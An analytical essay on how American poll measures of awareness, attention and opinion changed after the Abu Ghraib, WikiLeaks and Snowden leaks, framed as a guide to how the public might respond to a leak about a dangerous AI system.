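# Public opinion after major surveillance and war leaks, and what it suggests about a leak on AI

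## The three leaks and how polls measure the public's response

American pollsters have thoroughly documented how the public reacts to leaks about war and surveillance, mainly in three cases. In 2004 the press obtained photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq. In 2010 the website WikiLeaks published several hundred thousand military and diplomatic files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents on the agency's surveillance of telephone and internet traffic. These cases are relevant to artificial intelligence because, if an insider leaked evidence that a company had built a dangerous AI system, the effect would depend partly on whether the public kept pressing for action after the first headlines.

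A leak is the release of secret information by someone not authorised to release it. An official disclosure is the release of damaging information by the organisation responsible or by a government. Scandals often involve both, as Abu Ghraib did.

### What came out, and who released it

American forces reopened Abu Ghraib, a prison outside Baghdad, in August 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq. Between October and December, military police at the prison stripped, beat and sexually humiliated detainees, and photographed the abuse. CBS broadcast some of the pictures on *60 Minutes II* on 28 April 2004. They included a hooded prisoner standing on a box with wires attached to his hands, and naked prisoners stacked in a pyramid, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Photos Show U.S. Troops Apparently Abusing Iraqis*. Seymour Hersh then wrote a series of articles on the prison for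 *The New Yorker*. The authorities punished eleven soldiers, several of them with prison, and demoted the brigadier general who ran detainee operations. No senior officer or senior civilian official faced prosecution, according to *Abu Ghraib* by the historian Brian Drohan.

The military had disclosed the outline of the story before the photographs leaked. A soldier reported the abuse to his superiors in January 2004, and the Army opened a criminal investigation on 14 January. Two days later the command in Baghdad announced an inquiry without giving its scope, nature or location, according to Voice of America's *US Military Investigates Alleged Detainee Abuse in Iraq* (2004). The next day *Inquiry Ordered Into Reports Of Prisoner Abuse* (Schmitt, 2004), in the *New York Times*, named the prison. A second inquiry, under Major General Antonio Taguba, found "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal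 abuses". In *United States, The Taguba Report*, Taguba wrote that he had left out the photographs because of their sensitivity and the coming prosecutions. On 20 March Brigadier General Mark Kimmitt told reporters that six soldiers faced charges including cruelty, assault and indecent acts (Voice of America, *Text of remarks by U.S. Brigadier General Mark Kimmitt*, 2004).

A careful newspaper reader could have known about the abuse and the charges more than five weeks before the broadcast. When a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, in May why the military had not made the allegations public earlier, he cited the January press release, according to *Officials address Iraqi detainee abuse issue* (2004). The military had kept back the details, and above all the pictures. Democracy Now! reported that General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked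 CBS to delay showing them, and that the network waited two weeks past its planned date of 14 April. This makes the case harder to use as evidence about leaks. A poll from February or March 2004 is not quite a clean "before" measurement, and nobody can tell from this case alone how much of the reaction came from the leaking and how much from the images.

The WikiLeaks files of 2010 were nearly all text. They came out in three collections:

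- The Afghan war logs, released on 25 July, held about 90,000 classified reports by the count in Pew Research Center's *PEJ News Coverage Index* (2010).
- The Iraq war logs, nearly 400,000 Army field reports, followed on 22 October.
- The diplomatic cables, messages between the State Department and its embassies, began to appear on 28 November. WikiLeaks held about 250,000 of them and at first published only a small part.

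All of this material came from Chelsea Manning (then Bradley Manning), an Army intelligence analyst. The Army arrested her in May, before the first of the three releases. WikiLeaks gave the files to several newspapers in advance, including the *Guardian*, and most people who learned anything from the files learned it from the parts journalists selected.

Snowden's disclosures began on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not the conversations. A day later the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained emails and other data from American internet companies. Snowden named himself as the source on 9 June, from Hong Kong. American prosecutors charged him that month, and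 he went on to Russia, where he stayed. Reporters kept publishing from his documents for many months, so the leak has no clear end date. In response, President Barack Obama proposed changes to the NSA's data collection in a speech on 17 January 2014.

In an earlier surveillance leak, in December 2005, the *New York Times* reported that President George W. Bush had secretly authorised the NSA after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to monitor the international calls and emails of people inside the United States without the warrants that the law normally required. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed the programme the next day. In May 2006 *USA Today* added that the agency had been collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans. The case is a useful comparison with Snowden's because the subject is very similar but the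 president belonged to the other party.

### Awareness, attention, opinion and salience

Polls taken after a leak measure four different things, and news reports often run them together as "the public's reaction".

Awareness is whether people have heard of the matter at all. Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) reports a telephone survey of 1,512 adults on 12–16 June 2013, a week after the first stories. Asked how much they had heard about the government collecting information on calls, emails and other online communications, 51% said "a lot", 35% "a little" and 14% "nothing at all". Awareness was high for a programme that had been secret until that month.

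Polls usually measure attention, meaning how many people follow a story, by the share who say they follow it "very closely". Awareness tends to last after attention falls, because a person can hear a lot about a story in one evening and never think of it again. Pew used to ask about attention every week, and separately tracked how much of the newshole (the total space and time news outlets have for news) each story filled.

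Opinion after a leak can mean which side people take on the secret programme, the act of leaking it, or the leaker. In that same June 2013 survey, about half the respondents thought the leak served the public interest, but a majority still wanted the leaker prosecuted. A headline that the public "supports" or "opposes" a leak may be based on a question about any of the three.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Gallup measures it with an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, which it has asked since 1939 and monthly since March 2001, according to *In U.S., Fewer Mention Economic Issues as Top Problem*. The question registers sudden public worries well. After an oil rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the share naming natural disaster relief rose from 1% in May to 18% in June, then fell to 7% in July. Gallup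 (2010) suggested that the share fell because the spill was no longer new or because people had grown more confident that someone would fix it, but the poll results don't show which explanation is right.

Another method is to read out a list of issues and ask which should be a top priority for the president and Congress. This measures concern only about the issues on the list. Pew Research Center's *Deficit Reduction Declines as Policy Priority* (2014) reports a January 2014 poll that listed 20 issues, including defending the country from terrorism (73% called it a top priority) and global trade (28%), but nothing on surveillance or privacy. The list therefore could not have measured public concern about Snowden's disclosures, which had begun seven months earlier, however widespread that concern was.

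The four measures move separately, as the months after June 2013 show most clearly. Approval of the NSA's data collection dropped. Yet Gallup (2014), which interviewed 1,018 people on 5–8 January, found that Americans were dissatisfied with government surveillance of citizens but tended to rank it low among the issues government should address. Surveillance had not displaced ordinary worries in the first weeks either. In Gallup's *Economy Remains a Diminished Top Problem in U.S* (2013), a poll of 10–14 July, 23% named the economy as the top problem and 19% named jobs.

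Awareness can also stay low when the government wants to raise it. Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) reports a survey from 15–19 January, which began before the president's speech and ended after it. Of the people interviewed from the day of the speech onwards, half had heard nothing at all about his proposals and only 8% had heard a lot.

Judging what a leak achieves requires looking at both public opinion and its salience, meaning how important people consider the issue. Public pressure, as political science would use the term, is opinion strong and salient enough that officials expect consequences for ignoring it. If a majority disapproves of a programme but ranks it below the economy, jobs and schools, officials have little reason to hurry.

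### When a change counts as a change

Nearly all the evidence on these leaks comes from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. This method shows net change but not who changed their minds. If approval falls from 48% to 40%, perhaps 8% of the public stopped approving of the programme and nobody started, or perhaps 20% stopped and 12% started. Only a panel, which questions the same people each time, can distinguish these cases.

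Poll results also vary by chance from one sample to the next. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call the margin of error a poll's "wiggle room". Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times with a margin of 3 points at the 95% confidence level, about 95 of the results would land within 3 points of the true figure.

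Pew's surveys of June 2013 (1,512 adults) and January 2014 (1,504 adults) each had a margin of error of 2.9 points. The textbook formula for a simple random sample of 1,504 people, 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,504), gives about 2.5. Pew's margin is larger because pollsters weight their samples to match the population in age, education, race and so on, which makes the estimates less stable.

To compare two polls one has to allow for error in both. The errors are independent, and will sometimes cancel, so the margins do not simply add up to 5.8. Their squares add:

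√(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points

Approval of "the government's collection of telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts" went from 48% in June to 40% in January, and Pew asked the question in the same words both times. A gap smaller than about 4.1 points between the two surveys could easily be chance, but this one was 8 points. Actual approval fell by somewhere between about 4 and 12 points.

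The share who thought the leak served the public interest went from 49% to 45%. That four-point drop is just short of the gap needed to show a change, so this opinion may not have moved at all. The evidence for a change is weaker still because Pew put the question to only half its January sample, 765 people, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. That raises the gap needed to √(2.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.0 points. Pew also changed the wording, from "the release of this classified information" in June to "Edward Snowden's leak" in January. The margin of error doesn't account for differences caused by phrasing, known as wording effects.

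Earlier questions in a survey can also distort the answers to later ones. Between those two surveys, in a Pew poll that ran from 30 October to 6 November 2013, 34% said that Snowden's leak had served the public interest. Pew had asked this after a series of questions on foreign policy and terrorism, and warned readers of the different context. Across the three surveys, support appeared to fall sharply and then recover by 11 points in about ten weeks, but the difference in context probably explains much of that recovery.

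A change in opinion within a smaller group has to be larger to be statistically significant. For Democrats, whose margin of error was 5.2 points in both surveys, the change has to reach about 7.4 points; for Republicans, of whom there were fewer, about 8.3. Findings of no change need the same caution. Pew reported that opinion of the NSA programme was no different in the two nights before Obama's speech and the three nights that began with it, but each side of that comparison had only 700 or 800 interviews, so it would have missed a real shift of 4 or 5 points.

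A shift that passes the test is a real shift in the answers, but the leak may not have caused it. Between the same two surveys, Obama's job approval fell from 49% to 43%, which also passes the test. Some people who turned against the NSA's programme may have done so because they were turning against the president who defended it. With two polls and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the 8-point shift came from each cause, which is one reason to use survey experiments as well as trends.

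### The hypothesis

People often expect attention to a leak to rise at once and fade within weeks, opinion then to divide by party, and trust in the agencies concerned to shift later. We can test this expectation against these cases. The first part would be wrong if attention stayed high for months or rose again with each new batch of documents, which is a real possibility given Snowden's long run of disclosures. The second would be wrong if opinion moved by a similar amount among Republicans and Democrats, or had already divided before the leak. A fall in trust could be attributed to a leak only if the agencies' ratings fell after attention had faded, and by more than ratings of the rest of government fell over the same years.

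## How fast attention rose and fell

Testing whether attention to a leak fades within weeks requires measurements about a week apart. Pew Research Center has them for the WikiLeaks releases because in 2010 it ran two weekly indexes, a survey of the stories people followed and a count of the stories news outlets ran. Far fewer measurements exist for Abu Ghraib and Snowden.

### How the two indexes worked

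For the News Interest Index, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 adults between Thursday and Sunday each week. They read out a short list of the week's stories and asked how closely the person had followed each one, with four answers from "very closely" to "not at all closely". They then asked which story the person had followed most closely. This question gives much lower figures because people could name only one story. Each survey had a margin of error of 4 points, so a change of less than about 5.7 points between two surveys could be sampling error. Pew Research Center asked about attention roughly once a month from 2001 to 2006 and weekly from 2007, according to its *Public's Top Stories of the Decade* (2010).

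The Project for Excellence in Journalism, then part of Pew, produced the News Coverage Index. Its researchers measured how much of the space and airtime for news each subject filled, from Monday to Sunday, across 52 newspapers, news websites, radio programmes and television channels. The index covered about 1,100 stories in a typical week in the summer of 2010, according to Pew Research Center's *Afghanistan Tops the News* (2010). Next TV's *PEJ* (2010) says the index began in January 2007, so it does not cover Abu Ghraib or the NSA stories of 2005 and 2006.

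The count leans towards television, which supplied 57% of the 50,508 stories in the Project for Excellence in Journalism's *The Year in News 2010*. It includes only front-page stories from newspapers, so a paper could follow up a leak for weeks on its inside pages without affecting the count.

At the end of the year, Pew Research Center's *Press Coverage and Public Interest* (2011) compared news coverage with public interest. Across all the weekly readings, each additional point of coverage went with about one more point of interest, but coverage accounted for only 42% of the variation in interest. On the biggest events, the public stayed interested long after coverage had dropped. In mid-August, 44% of people were still following the Gulf of Mexico oil spill more closely than any other story, though it made up just 3% of news coverage. Coverage usually exceeded interest on stories about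 Washington, and Pew counted the diplomatic cables among them.

Leaks have never been among the most closely followed news. Pew's list of the top stories of 2001–2010 includes no leaks. It runs from the 11 September attacks, which 78% followed very closely in October 2001, down to stories that reached 50%. The highest figure for any leak in the table below is 41%.

| Leak | What the pollster or researchers measured | First reading | Later reading |
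|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib photographs | Followed the abuse story very closely | 41% (Gallup, early May 2004) | 34% (Pew, 3–13 June 2004) |
| Abu Ghraib photographs | Followed news from Iraq very closely | 54% (Pew, April 2004) | 39% (3–13 June 2004) |
| NSA phone records, 2006 | Followed the story very closely | 33% (Pew, 27 April–22 May 2006) | – |
| Afghan war logs | Followed news from Afghanistan very closely | 34% (Pew, 29 July–1 August 2010) | 30% (9–12 September), 23% (30 September–3 October) |
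| Afghan war logs | Leak and war, share of newshole | 19% (26 July–1 August 2010) | 3% (2–8 August) |
| Iraq war logs | Leak, share of newshole | 2% (18–24 October 2010) | – |
| Diplomatic cables | Followed the story very closely | 30% (Pew, 2–5 December 2010) | 18% (9–12 December) |
| Diplomatic cables | Leak, share of newshole | 16% (29 November–5 December 2010) | 10% (6–12 December), 5% or less (13–19 December) |
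| Snowden | Followed the Verizon story very closely | 27% (Pew, 6–9 June 2013) | – |
| Snowden | Had heard at least a little about the data collection | 86% (Pew, 12–16 June 2013) | 87% (Pew, published March 2015) |
| Snowden | Had heard a lot about Obama's proposed changes | 8% (Pew, January 2014) | – |

A dash marks a measure with only one known reading.

### The war logs

WikiLeaks released the Afghan files on a Sunday, and by the end of that week 34% of Pew's 1,003 respondents said they were following news from Afghanistan very closely, the highest share since December 2009. The share was 22% when Pew last asked, on 15–18 July, two weeks before. Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Leak of Afghanistan Documents* dates the 22% to "the previous week", but Pew didn't ask about Afghanistan that week. The 12-point rise is about twice the size that sampling error could easily produce.

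Other news from Afghanistan seems unlikely to have caused the rise, although the question was about the war as a whole. The WikiLeaks story made up 13% of news coverage that week, and other coverage of the war made up 6%. The war had also made up 6% in the week of 5–11 July, according to RBR (2010), a broadcasting trade publication, so the leak was the main thing that had changed.

Even so, 27% of respondents in the same survey had heard nothing about the leak, while 37% had heard a lot and 36% a little. About as many had heard of President Obama's appearance that week on *The View*, a daytime talk show (35% a lot and 40% a little). Only 11% named Afghanistan as the story they had followed most closely, compared with 39% who named the oil spill.

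The leak and the war together then fell from 19% of news coverage to 3% in a week, according to Pew Research Center's *A Tough Economy and a Plugged Leak Top the News* (2010). The war was at 3% again in the next week's count, published by RBR, and had also averaged 3% over the first five months of the year, so the leak brought it one week of extra coverage. During that week of extra coverage, officials argued that the files held little news. Obama said they revealed no issues that had not already been part of the public debate, and John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called them "not particularly game changing".

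Readers and viewers did not seem tired of the story. When Pew asked about the amount of coverage in the first week, 41% said the leak had received too little and 15% too much. This may be weak evidence that people wanted more, since 42% also said the economy received too little, even though it took up a tenth of news coverage.

Public interest in the war lasted longer than the coverage. Pew's next readings were 30% on 9–12 September and 29% on 23–26 September, both within sampling error of 34%. By 3 October attention had dropped to 23%, its level before the leak. The press lost interest in a week, while the public took something like two months, if the September readings still reflect the leak. They may not, because Pew has no August reading, Afghanistan held a parliamentary election in September, and interest had been 29% in early July, after Obama dismissed General Stanley McChrystal and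 before the leak.

The Iraq war logs were more than four times as large as the Afghan logs but got very little attention in the United States. They made up 2% of the news coverage Pew Research Center tracked in the week of 18–24 October, about a sixth of the Afghan logs' share. The gap is partly due to timing, because WikiLeaks released the Iraq files on a Friday, leaving only three days in that week. Over those three days, they made up 8% of coverage.

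The larger obstacle was the congressional elections of 2 November, which took up 38% of news coverage in the week of the release, 42% in the next and 57% in the week of the vote. Clint Hendler of the *Columbia Journalism Review* offered other explanations on a WNYC Studios programme about the press. He said that Americans were still arguing about policy in Afghanistan but no longer about Iraq, that newspapers had reported many of the abuses years earlier, and that the press had already debated WikiLeaks itself in July. News outlets also gave much of their attention to the organisation's founder, Julian Assange, who was under investigation in Sweden over alleged sexual assault.

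European papers kept covering the story. Gavin MacFadyen, who directed the Centre for Investigative Journalism in London, told the programme that the *Guardian* and *Le Monde* had run pieces every day, often on the front page. The *New York Times* had opened with a front-page story and several sidebars, after which the story "petered out", in the presenter's words. Both the *Times* and the *Guardian* had worked with WikiLeaks on the Afghan files, so access to the organisation doesn't explain the difference. The election explains some of it, and an editorial decision in London to keep going probably does too. Nobody on the programme gave a count of European coverage to compare with Pew's.

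The same presenter said the Afghan logs had produced "weeks of press coverage". Pew's figures don't support that, at least for front pages and broadcast news.

### The diplomatic cables

The cables received the most coverage of the three releases. Pew Research Center's *Taxes, Debt and Leaks Dominate the Week* (2010) reports that they took up 16% of news coverage in their first full week and were the second-biggest story in each of the five kinds of media. The public was less interested. According to Pew's *Most Say WikiLeaks Release Harms Public Interest*, 30% of 1,003 adults followed the story very closely, but only 7% ranked it first. Tensions between North and South Korea received 2% of coverage that week, and 16% ranked them first.

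A week later, 18% of the public was following the WikiLeaks story very closely, and it made up 10% of news coverage. Pew Research Center's *Tax Cut Deal Captures Public and Media Attention* (2010) carried the line "Interest in WikiLeaks Down". This looks like the clearest evidence in the table that attention faded, but it has two problems.

Pew changed its question from "the release of classified documents about U.S. diplomatic relations by the Wikileaks website" in the first week to "news about WikiLeaks and the arrest of its founder" in the second. The new wording matched the news, as Assange was a lead figure in 45% of that week's WikiLeaks stories (Pew Research Center, 2010). But a person who had lost interest in the arrest and was still reading about the cables might well have answered the two questions differently.

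Attention to unrelated stories also dropped between the same two surveys. The share following very closely fell from 52% to 39% for the economy and from 29% to 18% for the policy on gay people in the military. These falls are about as large as the one for WikiLeaks, and Pew's wording for each story was the same in both weeks. The previous week had brought a bad jobs report and Senate hearings on the military policy, which could explain the falls. The second sample may also have contained fewer people who follow the news closely. Either way, some of the 12-point drop for WikiLeaks may have had nothing to do with how people felt about the leak. The share who put WikiLeaks first fell only from 7% to 6%.

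By the third week, the WikiLeaks story ranked fifth in news coverage, behind three stories that each had 5%, and reporters were concentrating on Assange's bail hearing, according to Pew Research Center's *Tax Bill Drove the News Last Week* (2010). Bloggers stayed interested longer. Adweek's *New Media Index* reports that WikiLeaks still accounted for 35% of the news links they shared in the week of 20–24 December. But bloggers were a small and unusually engaged group, so their links are weak evidence of the general public's interest.

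### Abu Ghraib and Snowden

Nobody measured attention weekly in 2004. In early May, within two weeks of the CBS broadcast, Gallup found 41% following the prisoner abuse story very closely. Pew Research Center's *Public Support for War Resilient*, a survey of 1,806 adults conducted on 3–13 June, put the figure at 34%. Pew called this "down slightly", which is fair because the two figures come from different pollsters. High petrol prices drew far more attention in June, at 58%. People who disapproved of President Bush were more likely to be following the abuse story than people who approved of him, by 42% to 30%.

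Attention to Iraq in general fell further, from 54% in April to 39% in June. Pew noted that it was already lower before Ronald Reagan died on 5 June, so coverage of his funeral can't be the whole reason. But the fall is not good evidence that attention to the leak wore off. Attention was already 54% in April, when insurgents were fighting American troops in Fallujah, and it was still 54% in May, after the photographs came out, so the photographs may not have added to the number of people following the war.

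There is a good early measure of attention to the Snowden leak, but very little after it. Pew Research Center's *June 6-9, 2013 Omnibus Final Topline* (2013) reports a survey of 1,004 adults that began the day after the *Guardian*'s first story. It found that 27% had followed the news about Verizon's call records very closely and 35% not at all closely. A question added on 7 June, about the collection of emails and other online activity from internet companies, had almost the same result (26% very closely). For the comparable 2006 story about the NSA's collection of phone records, the topline gives 33% very closely and 16% not at all closely. The Snowden leak, though better known, did not begin with a larger audience. But people surveyed in 2013 had had at most four days to follow the story, whereas the 2006 survey ran for nearly four weeks.

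A week later the story had spread, and 51% of respondents told Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about it. That share was 61% among people aged 65 and over, but 44% among those under 30. Among Republicans, it was 75% for those who agreed with the Tea Party, the anti-government movement of those years, and 42% for the rest.

After that, no survey seems to have asked the same question until Pew's later privacy research. When only 8% had heard a lot about Obama's proposals in January 2014, Security Magazine's *Poll says Public Mostly Not Interested in NSA Surveillance Debate* (2014) took it to mean that most Americans were tuning out the policy debate. The drop from 51% to 8% doesn't show how fast attention to Snowden faded, because the two figures come from different questions. The first was about a secret programme that had filled the news for more than a week, and the second was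 about a speech that Obama gave on a Friday, with interviewing finished by Sunday. Pew Research Center found that another 41% had heard a little about the proposals, which is not unusual for a two-day-old policy speech.

The only later result from a question similar to the June one shows no decline. In March 2015, FCW's *When Americans approve of government surveillance* (2015) reported Pew's finding that 87% had heard at least a little about the programmes, compared with 86% in June 2013. Knowledge of the programmes had lasted nearly two years. But the figure would still be 87% even if most people had moved from "a lot" to "a little", and it doesn't show how many were still following the news.

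### Working out a half-life

One way to compare these falls is to ask how long attention takes to halve. If it shrinks by the same proportion every day, the attention half-life is

h = t × ln 2 / ln(start / end)

where t is the number of days between the two readings and ln is the natural logarithm. For attention to the cables, with 30% and then 18% seven days later:

h = 7 × 0.693 / ln(30/18) = 4.85 / 0.511 ≈ 9.5 days

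The same sum for other falls gives:

- coverage of the cables (16% to 10% in a week): 10.3 days
- coverage of the Afghan war (19% to 3% in a week): 2.6 days
- attention to Abu Ghraib (41% to 34% in about five weeks): roughly 130 days

Stories other than leaks can also fade from the news within days. Coverage of the rescue of 33 Chilean miners in October 2010 fell from 21% of the newshole to 1% in a week, a half-life of 1.6 days.

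These numbers are much less exact than they look. Given the sampling error in both surveys, the half-life of attention to the cables could be anywhere from about 7 to about 16 days, and the changed question adds more uncertainty. The Abu Ghraib figure comes from surveys by two pollsters.

The deeper problem is that the formula assumes attention falls by a constant proportion, which is what one would like to find out. If the second of two readings is lower, both that kind of curve and a straight line will fit them. If the share of people following the cables had kept falling by 12 points a week, it would have reached zero by the middle of the third week. With a steady half-life of 9.5 days, about 6% would still have been following them after three weeks. Two readings aren't enough to tell these cases apart, or to rule out a third in which attention falls quickly to a floor and stays there.

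Where there is a third reading, a constant rate of decline predicts it poorly. If coverage of the Afghan war had kept falling at its first-week rate, it would have been about 0.5% in the week of 9–15 August. It was 3%, no lower than the week before. At their first-week rate, the cables would have had about 6% in their third week, slightly more than the 5% or less they had. Attention to Afghanistan, unlike coverage of it, barely changed for eight weeks and then fell 6 points in one. A half-life can reasonably describe how steep a drop was, but it is not a reliable way to forecast attention to a leak a month later.

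### Downs's cycle and the research on decay

The best-known theory of why public interest fades is the "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) to explain why Americans' new enthusiasm for protecting the environment would probably not last. The cycle has five stages. First, a problem exists, often in a bad state, but only experts and interest groups care about it. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem. Third, people gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would inconvenience those who benefit from the present arrangement. Fourth, they become discouraged or bored, and interest declines. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals, but more than it had before the cycle began, and the agencies and programmes set up in the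 meantime continue to operate.

Downs thought only some issues went through this cycle, and that they shared three features: the problem hurt a minority much more than it hurt most people, the arrangements causing it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem was not exciting enough to hold an audience by itself. Detainee abuse and the conduct of a distant war fit all three fairly well. Surveillance fits the first badly, because 54% of Americans told Pew in June 2013 that the government had probably collected data on their own calls or emails.

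The theory matches the broad pattern in the table, where attention to Afghanistan and Abu Ghraib rose or stood high after a dramatic event and then declined. Its explanation for the decline looks wrong, at least for the press. Downs argues that people lose interest as they realize how expensive the remedy is, which takes time. Coverage of the Afghan logs fell by more than four-fifths in a week, when Congress had hardly begun to discuss any remedy. News outlets ran out of new material, or had a jobs report and a disaster to cover.

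The last stage does not show up in the war figures either. Coverage of Afghanistan returned to its early 2010 level, and in October attention to it was back at its mid-July level of 21–23%. The only figure in the table that might match that stage is the 87% who still knew about NSA data collection in 2015. But Downs was writing about national problems over years, so a news story over a few weeks is a poor test of his theory.

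Later researchers described attention with curves fitted to records of online behavior, rather than with stages. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and collective attention*, followed stories on digg.com, a site where users voted for news items. They found that a story's novelty had a half-life of about an hour, and that the decline slowed as the story aged. Candia and colleagues (2019), in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention*, studied songs, films, patents, scientific papers and biographies. They found that attention fell quickly while people were still talking about a subject, then much more slowly once it depended on written records. Coverage of the Afghan war followed this pattern, dropping steeply and then leveling off. Attention to the Snowden leaks might fit it too, if awareness is what remains in the slow phase.

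I would not rely heavily on the resemblance, because three weekly readings could fit many curves, and clicks and citations measure something different from poll answers.

### One release or many

A story may last longer when journalists publish it in instalments, as they did with Snowden's material over many months. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted, Hövel and colleagues (2019) explain the rise and fall of online topics partly by people running out of things to say about them, and a new batch of documents gives people more to say. MacFadyen made the same case from experience. He recalled that when the *Sunday Times* ran front-page reports week after week on thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, they had no effect at first and an enormous one by the twelfth week. He also said that it took seven television programmes on asbestos disease over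 four months to get the law changed. These are a campaigning journalist's recollections of cases that worked, and he did not mention any long series that readers ignored.

WikiLeaks' three releases in 2010 came out weeks or months apart, so they offer a rough test of whether a new release revives attention. The first took 13% of the newshole in its first week. The Iraq logs took only 2%, as they competed with an election and editors considered the subject old. The cables took 16%, bringing the subject back at full strength four months after the first release. WikiLeaks published the cables in installments, with only a small part of the collection online at the start, but coverage still fell in each of the next two weeks. It was mostly Assange's arrest that kept the story going in that period.

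In Snowden's case, it is hard to separate the effect of events on public attention from the effect of publishing the leak in instalments. On 24 July 2013, seven weeks after the first story, the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a limit on the NSA's collection of phone records (Pew Research Center, *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program*, 2013). Obama gave his speech six months later. Both events would have put surveillance back in the news even if reporters had had no more documents to publish. Editors also tend to serialise leaks they expect people to care about, so a long-running story may have lasted because of its subject rather than because it was published in instalments.

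Testing whether serial publication sustained attention would require weekly measurements of attention through the second half of 2013, compared with the dates of new stories. If attention jumped after each important story and settled a little higher each time, serial publication would explain why it lasted. Daily records of what people searched for and read online come closer to such measurements than any survey does.

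## Opinion about the wars after Abu Ghraib and WikiLeaks

People can stop following a story after it has changed their minds, so fading attention doesn't show whether a leak had any effect. Pew asked the same questions about the war in Iraq before and after CBS broadcast the Abu Ghraib photographs, and Gallup did so about the war in Afghanistan before and after the WikiLeaks release of July 2010. Opinion of each war worsened in the first poll after the leak, but it recovered within about five weeks for Iraq and by November for Afghanistan.

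### Iraq in the spring of 2004

Most Americans saw the Abu Ghraib photographs. Pew Research Center's *Iraq Prison Scandal Hits Home, But Most Reject Troop Pullout* (2004) reports a survey of 1,800 adults on 3–9 May. Pew added questions about the scandal on 5 May, and 76% of the 1,203 people asked had seen some of the pictures. A month earlier, 55% had seen pictures or video from Fallujah, where attackers had killed four American contractors and desecrated their bodies.

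Pew's regular questions about the war cover both events. The photographs came out between the late April survey and the May one.

| Percentage of adults | Mid-March 2004 | Early April | Late April | 3–9 May | 3–13 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War going very or fairly well | 61 | 57 | 55 | 46 | 57 |
| Using force was the right decision | 55 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 55 |
| Keep troops in Iraq until it has a stable government | – | 50 | 53 | 53 | 51 |
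| Approve of Bush's performance as president | 46 | 43 | 48 | 44 | 48 |

The share who thought the war was going well fell by 9 points in about two weeks. The May survey had a margin of error of 2.5 points. If the late April survey had a margin of 4 points, as a sample of about 1,000 would, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4.7 points between the two, so this fall was real. The share who thought the war was the right decision fell by 3 points, and Bush's approval fell by 4. Both changes could be due to chance. Support for keeping troops in Iraq did not change.

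Gallup recorded a larger shift on a different question. The share of Americans who thought the war was "not worth it" rose from 47% to 54% in a week, according to Dawn's *Bad news for US president* (2004). Andrew Kohut, Pew's director, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Confidence in Bush, Iraq War Is Sinking, Polls Show* that the Abu Ghraib photographs had clearly had a big impact on public opinion. In the same article, the Republican pollster Neil Newhouse predicted that Bush would recover "once we get by this prisoner situation".

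Much of that year's decline came before the photographs appeared. Between early January and late April, the share who thought the war was going well fell from 70% to 55%, and Bush's approval fell from 58% to 48%. Approval of his handling of Iraq fell from 59% in January to 40% in early April, just after the Fallujah killings, according to Pew Research Center (2004). The share who thought the war was going well fell 24 points in total between January and May, so the photographs can account for at most 9 of those points. The beheading of an American hostage in Iraq can't account for any of the 9, because Pew finished interviewing before his killers released the video.

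By June, opinion of the war and of Bush had improved. Pew Research Center's May and June surveys each had a margin of error of 2.5 points, so a change between them must exceed about 3.5 points to be distinguished from sampling error. The share of people who believed the war was going well rose 11 points, far more than that. The share who called the war the "right decision" and Bush's approval rating each rose 4 points, just above the threshold.

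Ronald Reagan's death on 5 June probably explains the rise in Bush's approval. Among people Pew interviewed before it, 44% approved of Bush, the same as in May, and among those it interviewed afterwards 50% did. The handover of power to an Iraqi government, due on 30 June, is a more likely explanation for the change in views of how the war was going. Half the public now expected American troops to be out within two years, compared with 35% in a CBS News/New York Times poll in April. But 45% doubted that the Iraqis could form an effective government, while 41% thought they could. Pew suggested that people were becoming hardened to events in Iraq, and 35% said the people they knew were less emotionally involved in the news, up from 26% in May.

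One opinion that did not recover was that the war in Iraq had helped the fight against terrorism. The share who held it fell from 65% in 2003 to 50% in March 2004 and 43% in June. The Abu Ghraib photographs were published between March and June, but the Fallujah killings and two months of insurgent attacks also happened in that period.

### Support for the war into 2005 and after

Support for the war fell in later years. In June 2004, 55% of people polled by Pew called the war the right decision. In a Pew poll of 12–24 October 2005, reported by Media Matters, 48% called it the right decision and 45% the wrong one. By February 2008, according to Pew Research Center, 38% called it the right decision and 54% the wrong one.

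The timing of changes in the polls suggests that the Abu Ghraib photographs did not turn Americans against the Iraq war for good. The share who wanted the troops home as soon as possible fell from 44% in June 2004 to 36% in October. It then rose to 42% in February 2005 and 46% in June 2005, according to Pew Research Center's *Iraq News Increases Calls for Troop Withdrawal*, which attributed the rise to a "steady drip of negative news". American deaths in Iraq had risen from 774 in mid-May 2004 to more than 1,700. Support had also been falling for a year before the photographs were published. In ABC News/Washington Post polls, the share who thought the war worth fighting fell from 70% in April 2003 to 51% in April 2004, according to Center for American Progress' *What the Public Really Wants on Iraq*.

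Deaths may not fully explain opinion about the war either. *Public Opinion, the War in Iraq, and Presidential Accountability* (Voeten and Brewer, 2006) combined many polls into weekly estimates of what Americans believed about the war. In the early results, which Brewer summarised for Mystery Pollster's *Iraq the Vote* (2005), casualties and events explained a good deal of the variation in how successful people thought the war was, but not much of the variation in whether they supported it.

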